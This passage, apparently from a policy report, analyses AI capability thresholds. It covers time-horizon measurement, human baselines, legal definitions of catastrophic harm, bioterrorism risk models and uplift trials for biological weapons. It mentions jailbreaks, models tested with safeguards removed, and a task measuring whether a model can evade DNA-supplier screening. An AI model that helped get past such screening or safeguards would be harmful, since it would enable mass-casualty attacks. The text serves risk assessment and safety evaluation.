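where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If a task's human time equals the model's horizon, the expression in brackets inside σ is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The fit chooses the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

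By this method, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. At an 80% success rate, horizons were four to six times shorter. If the factor is five, o3 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 22 minutes, and 20% of the time on tasks that take about nine hours.

Because horizons are measured in human time, any error in the human times carries over to them directly. If every time in the suite were twice as long, every horizon would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in that rate than in any single model's horizon, since an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction.

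One source of error is that METR leaves out failed attempts. Of about 460 attempts at one large group of tasks, it used only the times of the 286 that succeeded. Suppose three people finish a task in two, three and four hours, and a fourth, who would have needed twelve, gives up. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours, but including the fourth person would raise it to 4.1. Leaving out such failures makes tasks seem shorter than they are, and models less capable. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruption or lack of the relevant expertise.

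Pay was another reason, because contractors could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors, although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with the models' horizons. Such a comparison would imply that o3 had already overtaken professional programmers.

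Familiarity with the work has an even larger effect. When METR gave contractors real problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A maintainer fixed one error in 5 minutes, while a contractor needed 81. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held for every task, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would be 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's time. The ratio is rough because the comparison used only five problems, but a time horizon is probably a better measure of whether a model could replace a newcomer than of whether it could replace someone who knows the system.

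Many of the human times for long tasks are estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for only five of these 31 and estimates the rest, while the earlier suite had measured times for six of its 14 long tasks. Long tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

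Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and the details of the calculation. The change of task suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### What a developer should report

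Readers can judge a baseline only if they know how the researchers collected it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Under STREAM, developers who use a human baseline should describe the participants and how they recruited them, give statistics on their performance, list any differences between the human test and the model's, and explain how they got participants to do their best. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

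Developers often leave out such details. Wei and colleagues (2025), cited by McCaslin and colleagues, found that reports may describe a model as "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise. Some reports give no human comparison even where one would be highly relevant.

The request to list differences between the two tests matters because even a change of format can make an old baseline useless. ProtocolQA was originally multiple-choice, and experts averaged 79% on that version. OpenAI's cut-off of 54% comes from a new baseline for its open-ended version. A model that scored 60% on the open-ended version would look well below expert level against the old baseline but above it against the new one.

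STREAM covers only reporting, so a poor baseline can meet the standard if the developer describes it fully. Liu and colleagues published both sets of prompts for two of their three tasks, along with their doubts about the baseline. This makes their study's weaknesses easy to see, but the same weaknesses might go unnoticed in a less open study.

### Sample size and claims about the best

Suppose ten experts take a test and average 22%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average) of 15 points. The standard error of the average is 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. With ten people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction, so the average for all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. A model that scores 30% therefore may or may not be better than the average expert. Halving the interval would take about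 four times as many experts.

A claim that a model is world-class needs far more people, because a small random sample will probably contain none of the best. If each expert has a 1% chance of being in the top 1% of the field, the chance that a sample of ten includes at least one such person is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

A random sample needs 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 1% of a profession. If the 36 virologists in OpenAI's comparison are a random sample of their profession, the chance is about 30%. At ABC-Bench's rate of $200 per task, 299 experts would cost about $60,000 for each task, which a large AI company could easily afford, but finding that many experts is harder. Even in a field of only 300 people, the researchers would need 189 of them for the same 95% chance.

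The same arithmetic applies when a model outperforms every expert tested. If 8% of a profession were better than the model, a random sample of 36 people would still miss all of them about 5% of the time, so outperforming all 36 can't confidently rule out a share that large. With nine experts, as on ABC-Bench's robot task, the corresponding share is 28%. The samples also aren't random. People who accept $200 for an afternoon of work, or who answer an email from a stranger, probably include fewer of a field's leaders than a random sample would.

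*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* forecasts that models will reach the level of top human performers by October 2027, but warns that data on human performance are sparse and collected inconsistently across difficulty levels. Without enough results from top performers, nobody knows what score a model has to reach to match them.

Researchers can recruit known top performers directly, as the AtCoder finals did with only 12 programmers. If the best people in the world take the test, researchers don't need to sample 299 others in the hope of including a top performer by chance.

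This works well where a ranking exists for the skill. Virology has no ranking for troubleshooting failed experiments. Choosing people by their publications or prizes may not work, because the head of a famous laboratory may not have done an experiment in years. Expertise at this level is also narrow. SecureBio wrote World Class Bio around knowledge that only a handful of people have, and its experts often answer only part of a test. A model can outscore each of them across biology and still be less accurate than each is in their own subject. Top performers, too, need enough time, their usual tools and a reason to try hard, or their scores will be too low. Under those conditions, a developer could show that its model outperforms particular leading specialists on particular tasks. To call the model world-class in virology, the developer would have to repeat the comparison across the field's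 specialities.

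## How much capability is enough to enable serious harm?

A human baseline shows how well a model performs a task, but not what people could do with its help. A model could outscore every virologist on a panel without making anyone more dangerous, while one that knows less than any of them could still enable thousands of people who know no virology to build a weapon. To find the level of ability that enables serious harm, a developer has to decide what counts as serious harm, work out what stops people from causing it now, and estimate how much the model would change those obstacles.

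### The size of the harm

American state laws set a lower threshold than METR's template, which uses thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. California's SB 53 (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

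A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each do $2 billion of damage, but none of them is a catastrophe under SB 53, because the law considers the damage from each incident separately. The law also sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a slightly different threshold, the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced that January, replaced this with California's definition almost word for word. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the new definition became law, effective 1 January 2027. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version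 of SB 53 also gives the figure as 100 people, so California had made the same change during drafting.

Other definitions set far higher thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum cites the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Some surveys of biological risk ask only about epidemics that kill more than 100,000. Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to harm "at severe scale", which its framework does not define in deaths or dollars. Two people who agree on what a model can do may therefore disagree about whether it enables serious harm, because one has 50 victims in mind and the other 100,000.

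### The minimal set of capabilities

Google DeepMind sets each Critical Capability Level at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company accepts the risk from a model that lacks part of this set, because the model should not be able to contribute substantially to the harm.

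*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research institute GovAI, examines one such path: how an individual, or a group of up to five people, might start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti found three barriers that make this very unlikely at present. The attackers need to know of a virus that would spread, have the laboratory skill to make it, and have a plan for getting the materials without detection. He described an AI capability that would weaken each barrier: discovering viruses, coaching people in the laboratory, and coaching them in planning an operation.

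The minimal set of capabilities depends on the attacker. A biology graduate with little laboratory experience may need coaching in both laboratory work and planning, while a working virologist needs much less coaching in laboratory work. A threshold that requires a model to provide both kinds of coaching would miss a model that helps only with planning, which might be enough for the virologist. This is probably why Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifies the people helped as well as the effect. It concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors" in reference scenarios that the framework does not describe.

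Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single step blocks every attempt, and that removing one would not guarantee success. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which stops some attackers and lets others through. On this view, a model makes harm more likely by degrees, whereas a set of required abilities suggests that each barrier is either standing or gone. Someone therefore has to decide how large an increase in the likelihood of harm is too large.

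### A worked example

The formula from Anterola and colleagues multiplies the yearly attempts, N, and the harm from each success, h, by a single chance of success, P. If an attacker has to pass k stages, and passing one makes the next neither easier nor harder, P is itself a product:

E[H] = N × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × h

The following figures are illustrative and describe no real weapon. Suppose 20 groups make an attempt each year, and each attempt has five stages, with a 25% chance of passing each one. The chance of passing all five is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand, which gives about 0.02 successes a year, or one every 51 years. Now suppose a model guarantees success at one stage. The chance of success rises to 0.25⁴, which gives about 0.08 successes a year, or one every 13 years.

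Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. If each success would kill 1,000 people, and society will tolerate 50 expected deaths a year from this source, the tolerated rate is 50/1,000, or 0.05 successes a year. The existing rate is 0.0195, so the minimum dangerous uplift is 0.05/0.0195, or about 2.6 times. The model that makes one stage certain multiplies the success rate by four, which exceeds this minimum, so it needs safeguards.

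A model can produce a 2.6-fold increase in less dramatic ways. It could raise the chance of passing one stage from 25% to 64%, or raise the chance at every stage from 25% to just over 30%. A tester who examined each stage separately might dismiss the smaller increases as noise.

The number of attempts changes the answer sharply:

| Attempts a year | Successes a year without the model | Successes a year with one stage certain | Uplift that reaches the limit of 0.05 |
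|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 10.2 times |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.078 | 2.6 times |
| 40 | 0.039 | 0.156 | 1.3 times |
| 60 | 0.059 | 0.234 | Already above the limit |

A model that removes a whole stage is still within the limit if there are five attempts a year, but one that raises the chance of success by a third exceeds it if there are 40. The model may also affect the number of attempts. If 20 more groups try because the task now looks feasible, the risk doubles even if no one becomes more skilled.

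Assuming the stages are independent can cause an even larger error, because a group that is good at one stage is usually good at the others. Suppose that one group in ten is skilled and passes each stage 70% of the time, while the rest pass each stage 20% of the time. The average chance of passing each stage is still 25%, so an analyst who studied the stages separately would see no difference from the first example. But the skilled groups pass all five stages 17% of the time, which raises the expected number of successes to 0.34 a year, about 17 times the original estimate, with 98% of that total coming from two skilled groups a year.

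Making one stage certain now raises the rate from 0.34 to 0.51 successes a year. This is an uplift of only 1.5 times, compared with four times before, because the skilled groups would probably have passed that stage anyway. But the increase of 0.17 is almost three times as large as in the first example. Correlation between the stages therefore makes the model look less dangerous under a threshold based on the uplift ratio, but more dangerous under one based on expected harm.

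### Compared with what?

Google measures uplift for all its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. In practice this is almost the same as OpenAI's baseline of the tools available in 2021, since few people used generative AI before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

The worked example illustrates how fast risk can grow under a moving baseline. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 30% over the best existing tool, no model comes near the limit of 2.6 times by that measure. But the increases multiply, so the chance of success is 2.9 times the original after four models and more than eight times after eight. With a fixed baseline, the fourth model would have exceeded the limit.

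Even a developer that uses a fixed baseline can bring back a moving one when it decides whether to release a model. After Google finds that a model has reached a threshold, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. In the example, the fourth model would count as dangerous, but the developer could still release it on the grounds that the third was almost as helpful.

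The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed standard could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, but every company can make the same argument about the others. When the Forum surveyed its members in 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its standard in response to a competitor only if it could confirm that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, publicly admitted the change, and kept its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

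SB 53 and the RAISE Act rule out part of this argument. Both exclude information that the public can already get in substantially similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model the laws cover. A company can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. It is less clear whether it can point to a chatbot's answer that someone has posted on an ordinary website.

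Fixed baselines will also become harder to measure. A trial needs a comparison group that works without AI, and as companies build AI into search engines and laboratory software, fewer people will have worked that way recently. In a few years, testers may have to reuse results from earlier comparison groups, whose members differed from the new participants in ways besides their use of AI.

### Estimates of epidemic risk

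Several researchers have tried to replace invented figures with real ones, mostly for biological attacks. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. Respondents also estimated the chance under thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached some level of ability by early 2026. If AI matched the best of five expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the chance at 1.5%.

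The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

The survey is weaker evidence about how much a model that scores well on the test adds to the risk. In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That is slightly lower than the 1.5% for a high score on a written test, even though making the virus is a much more direct step towards an epidemic. The experts may have taken the high score as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general, including in ways that would help skilled attackers. If so, the 1.5% is an estimate of the risk in a world where such models exist, and a developer cannot treat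 it as the effect of releasing one.

The experts in the same survey also considered a case in which developers kept powerful models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Their median estimate then fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to where it began. AI developers don't control the screening of DNA orders, so the level of AI capability that a society can tolerate depends partly on laws unrelated to AI.

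Righetti built his estimate from six inputs: how many people there are at each level of training, what share could make a virus, what share would get past detection, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic (more than 10,000 deaths within three years), and how many people would then die. He took values from past attacks, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey, and used simulation to carry the uncertainty in each input through to the result.

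He then changed some inputs to represent a specific capability threshold. In this scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make an influenza virus, and an expert panel judges that AI can help to produce a satisfactory plan of attack. Without safeguards, the results change as follows:

| | Without this AI | With this AI |
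|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% interval) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year (90% interval) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have less training than a PhD and Righetti assumes they are much less likely to try. The intervals overlap so widely that the upper end without AI is above the central estimate with it. The ratio between the two cases is probably more reliable than either figure, because the most uncertain inputs, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic, are the same in both.

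Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI's online abstract presents these figures as the author's own conclusion.

Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion a year and compares this with the $100 billion that he cites as OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But an average yearly loss is different from the size of a single event. An event that would cause $100 billion in damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The model in Righetti's example very easily reaches a $100 billion threshold for the size of an event, but only just reaches one for the average yearly loss. Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" could mean either.

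A later survey compared such forecasts with the results of an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in which novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the outcome. Their median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those with only the internet would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Of the three groups surveyed, virologists made the least accurate predictions, and people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts made the most accurate.

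This surprise changed the respondents' view of the danger only slightly. Among the 65 who answered again, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a future trial in which 25% of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. This fivefold uplift raised their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%.

In the product formula, five times the success means five times the risk. The forecasters' answer makes sense if about a third of the risk comes from people whom such help would affect. Multiplying that third by five and leaving the rest unchanged raises the total risk 2.3 times, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The remaining two-thirds could come from skilled attackers and laboratory accidents, which Parry and colleagues counted as human-caused. A developer who assumed that risk rises in proportion to novices' success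 would overestimate the effect.

### The case against the numbers

In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Respondents' estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, perhaps because they had learned something or perhaps because they were following the group.

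Experience will not settle the disagreement soon. If the true chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year, there is a 98.5% chance that ten years will pass without one. If it is 1% a year, that chance is still 90%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore provide almost no evidence about which estimate is right. Righetti cites the American advisory group JASON, which in 2007 made this objection to forecasts of rare events. He also points to analysts who reached opposite conclusions from similar models of nuclear terrorism.

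Some critics doubt that the danger is established well enough to be worth quantifying. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes how a flurry of media reports, often featuring the heads of think tanks and AI companies, influenced public debate and then policy. A precise-looking percentage can make a speculative scenario seem better supported than it is.

A threshold stated without numbers still rests on assumptions. A company that sets its threshold at "meaningful" help to novices has assumed something about how many novices would misuse that help, and nobody outside the company can examine the assumption. Righetti's published model lets readers substitute their own values. If a reader thinks attackers are ten times rarer than Righetti does, the estimated risk is ten times smaller. Such models help readers find which assumption a disagreement rests on and compare the effects of different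 abilities. They are not precise enough to show that a threshold belongs at ten percentage points of uplift rather than five.

### Why beating the best humans is the wrong test

In Righetti's main scenario, a model teaches graduates what people with doctorates already know how to do, which does not require it to exceed human experts. The danger comes from the number of people it could teach. A model with the knowledge of an average virologist that is available to millions could add more risk than a far more capable one that only a few laboratories can use. SB 53 also refers to "expert-level assistance", which a model can provide without matching the leading specialists.

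Ability beyond that of most experts matters for tasks that even experts would struggle with. Finding a new virus that would cause an epidemic, for example, would be major scientific work. When Righetti added the ability to find such a virus to the scenario, expected deaths rose from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, with a 90% interval from 3,000 to 984,000. Exceptional ability is part of the minimal set only for this path.

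A model can also beat the best humans without being dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go extremely well, but skill at Go gives no one a way to cause severe harm. The virology results support the same conclusion in a field where the danger is real. By April 2025, o3 had matched a team of leading virologists on a written test. That summer, novices in Active Site's trial worked with several of the models then available, some of them without their biosecurity safeguards, and did no better than novices without AI. The trial had 153 participants, and the percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But it found nothing like the improvement virologists had expected from the test scores.

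Persuasion is a harder case because it has obvious uses for people who want to do harm, and AI has outperformed some of the best humans at it. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions, which is about as strong a result as a test against world-class human performance could give.

Google has a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, which it marks as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably lead to additional expected harm at severe scale. A win over debate champions satisfies little of this definition, because it shows only that the model outperforms certain people. The threshold depends on how much listeners change their beliefs, whether they act on their new beliefs, and what happens if they do.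 Even the best persuaders might change few minds on a question that people care about deeply, so a model could beat them and still change few.

An AI system less persuasive than human experts could still do serious harm because it can talk to so many people. In a hypothetical election, a campaign wants to mislead ten million voters, 1% of whom are willing to have a long conversation with a stranger online. A debate champion would change the votes of 4% of those who talk, and an AI system would change 6%. If champions could hold all 100,000 conversations, they would gain 4,000 votes and the AI 6,000, so the AI's greater skill would account for 2,000 votes. But no campaign could hire enough champions. If the campaign could gain at most 500 votes without AI, through advertising, the AI would add 5,500. A system half as persuasive as the champions would still add 1,500, because it could talk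 to all 100,000 people at once and gain 2,000 votes.

Most of the added harm in this example comes from the number of conversations, and a model doesn't need to be better than the champions to cause it. Whether 5,500 votes amounts to serious harm depends on how close the election is and what the winner does. Opponents, journalists and election officials also have time to respond. Google gives similar reasons for not recommending costlier security for such models, saying that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

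Google calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and says it may change the threshold substantially. The minimal-set method starts from a path to severe harm, and nobody has described one for manipulation in as much detail as Righetti did for epidemics. To show that a model had reached the threshold, a tester would need to choose a setting where a change of mind has grave consequences, such as a financial panic, follow people long enough to see what they do, and compare the model with the advertising, call centres and human propagandists that a manipulator could already afford.

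## How are biological and chemical weapons thresholds tested?

Developers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon to test whether a model helps them, so they use substitutes: exam questions, design tasks on a computer, written plans of attack, and laboratory work with harmless materials. Each is closer to building a real weapon than the one before, but also slower and more expensive.

### What the thresholds require

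OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic has CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for new ones. Their current wording appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model available only to vetted users. Google DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level (CCL) that also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and in April 2026 Google added a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) below it.

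| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Words with no stated measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" help |
| Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | "Highly dangerous" |
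| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "Significantly" help, "serious potential" |
| CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need | "Functionally substitute" |
| TCL | Low to medium resourced actors | Carry out attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | "Material risk", "significant" |
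| CCL | Low to medium resourced actors | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | "Reference scenarios", "severe scale" |

High and CB-1 are similar, but a model could reach one without the other. OpenAI's wording covers only creating a threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it, so a model that helps someone make a dangerous substance but not spread it could reach High but not CB-1. Google's CCL covers help to people who are "low to medium resourced", whatever their skill, so it may exclude a rich novice but include a virologist with no money. Google also has no separate level for experts, so a model that helped only a well-funded state programme would not reach its CCL.

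Nobody can test these thresholds as written. To test "meaningful" or "significant" help, a developer has to specify a group of people, a task, a comparison group and the size of the increase that counts. One objection from ailabwatch was that the High threshold might mean enabling one novice in 10,000 or all of them, and this applies equally to CB-1. Google's levels are even harder for outsiders to test, because Google hasn't described the scenarios that a task would need to match. Google also gives no figure that separates severe harm from significant harm, so the same test result could be evidence for either level.

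Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new weapons on 26 May. The earlier version covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Two days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 called the revision a clarification and said the company's past arguments that its models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic made this judgement alone.

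The claim is plausible for past models, because a model that gives little help to a team of experts is unlikely to replace a world-leading specialist. But a model below the new threshold would not necessarily have been below the old one. For example, a model that halves the time an expert team needs, without replacing anyone on it, could plausibly have crossed the old threshold while falling well short of the new one.

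### Questions and design tasks

Knowledge questions are the cheapest test. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, compared with an expert average of 22.1%. Anthropic treats any score at or above that average as notable, while OpenAI's cut-off is 31%. Neither cut-off is an estimate of the score at which a model could help a novice build a weapon.

Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, argued in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer a test's questions probably adds little risk, but one that can may or may not be dangerous. They considered the VCT the best of the three most common public tests because its questions concern practical problems in virology. ProtocolQA asks a model to find errors that its designers inserted into published protocols,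 but an attacker could look up the correct version. They thought WMDP often resembled a science quiz.

In agentic design tasks, such as those in ABC-Bench, a model carries out many steps with software tools. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks that cover the whole design of a process for acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the cut-off of 0.80 on both. Such tasks can show that a model can do the computer work without an expert, but not that the design would work, because nobody builds it.

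One task tests whether a model can evade the safety checks of DNA suppliers. The model has to satisfy five criteria for each of ten pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 satisfied all five for only one. Anthropic warns that the automatic marking may reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not produce a working virus, and it plans to stop using the test.

Small software changes can also change which model scores higher. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic does not consider differences of this size meaningful. They matter little when both models are far above the cut-off, but could determine whether a model near the cut-off exceeds it.

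These tests leave out the person the model is supposed to help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full capability.

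### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

In a planning trial, people write a plan of attack without carrying it out. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

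The internet group averaged 25%. With access to Opus 4, the average was about 63%, or 2.53 times as high. This was well below the cut-off of at least five times that Anthropic had set as the sign of significant additional risk. But Anthropic concluded from its tests as a whole that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping novices, according to its *System card* (2025), and it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

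Ho and Berg pointed out that five times 25% is 125%, so if the rubric stops at 100%, no model could show an uplift of more than four times or reach the cut-off, however dangerous it was. They acknowledged that scores might be able to exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range or the rubric. Anthropic came closest to a reply in the system card itself, where it said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. The cut-off may have come from that model, but this wouldn't explain how a test score could reach it.

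A ratio of average scores is an awkward measure of uplift. A score of 25% corresponds to odds of one to three, and a score of 63% to odds of about 1.7 to one, so the same result is an uplift of about five times if measured in odds. The rubric also combines many steps into one score, while a real attacker has to complete all of them. In the earlier worked example, an attack has five independent stages with a 25% chance of passing each. If a model raised each chance 2.53 times, the chance of passing all five would rise about a hundredfold. Rubric marks are not chances of success, so this does not estimate Opus 4's effect, but it shows that a ratio of average scores can be very different from a ratio of risks.

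The groups were also small. If each had nine people, and individual scores typically varied by 20 points, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.4 and 4.4. Most of this uncertainty comes from the internet group, because its score was low enough that a difference of a few points changes the ratio a lot.

Anthropic later compared two groups of PhD biologists in trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Those with AI earned 64% of the marks and those with only the internet earned 37%, a ratio of 1.7. Experts start with more knowledge and have less room to improve, so the lower ratio does not mean that the newer model is less helpful. Graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

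### Novices in a laboratory

Someone who has never grown cells may fail even with a good plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial whose outcome Parry and colleagues' forecasters failed to predict. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to work with either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

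Over the eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with a set of objectives but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work without human help. They could make as many attempts as they wanted. The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which models the essential steps in making a virus. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

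Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on any single task either, though the AI group did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, this gap was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

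With so few successes, the main comparison would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. If 6.6% succeed without AI, AI would have to raise that rate to a little over 20%, roughly triple, for a trial of this size to have about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in people's skill and the tasks' difficulty. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that it helped. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have reduced success. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Still, the interval's upper limit makes a fivefold improvement on a typical task unlikely for models of that generation.

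The AI group also got further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped people start work they would otherwise have abandoned. With more time, some of them might have finished, but the trial can't show how many.

Chat records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes in the sequence analysis and material recommendations that participants needed for assembling DNA. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became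 more convinced that it would have helped.

### How high scores and a null result fit together

o3's score on the VCT and the novices' results in the trial can both be right, because the test and the trial measure different things. The novices used models of about the same generation as o3, so older models can't explain the gap.

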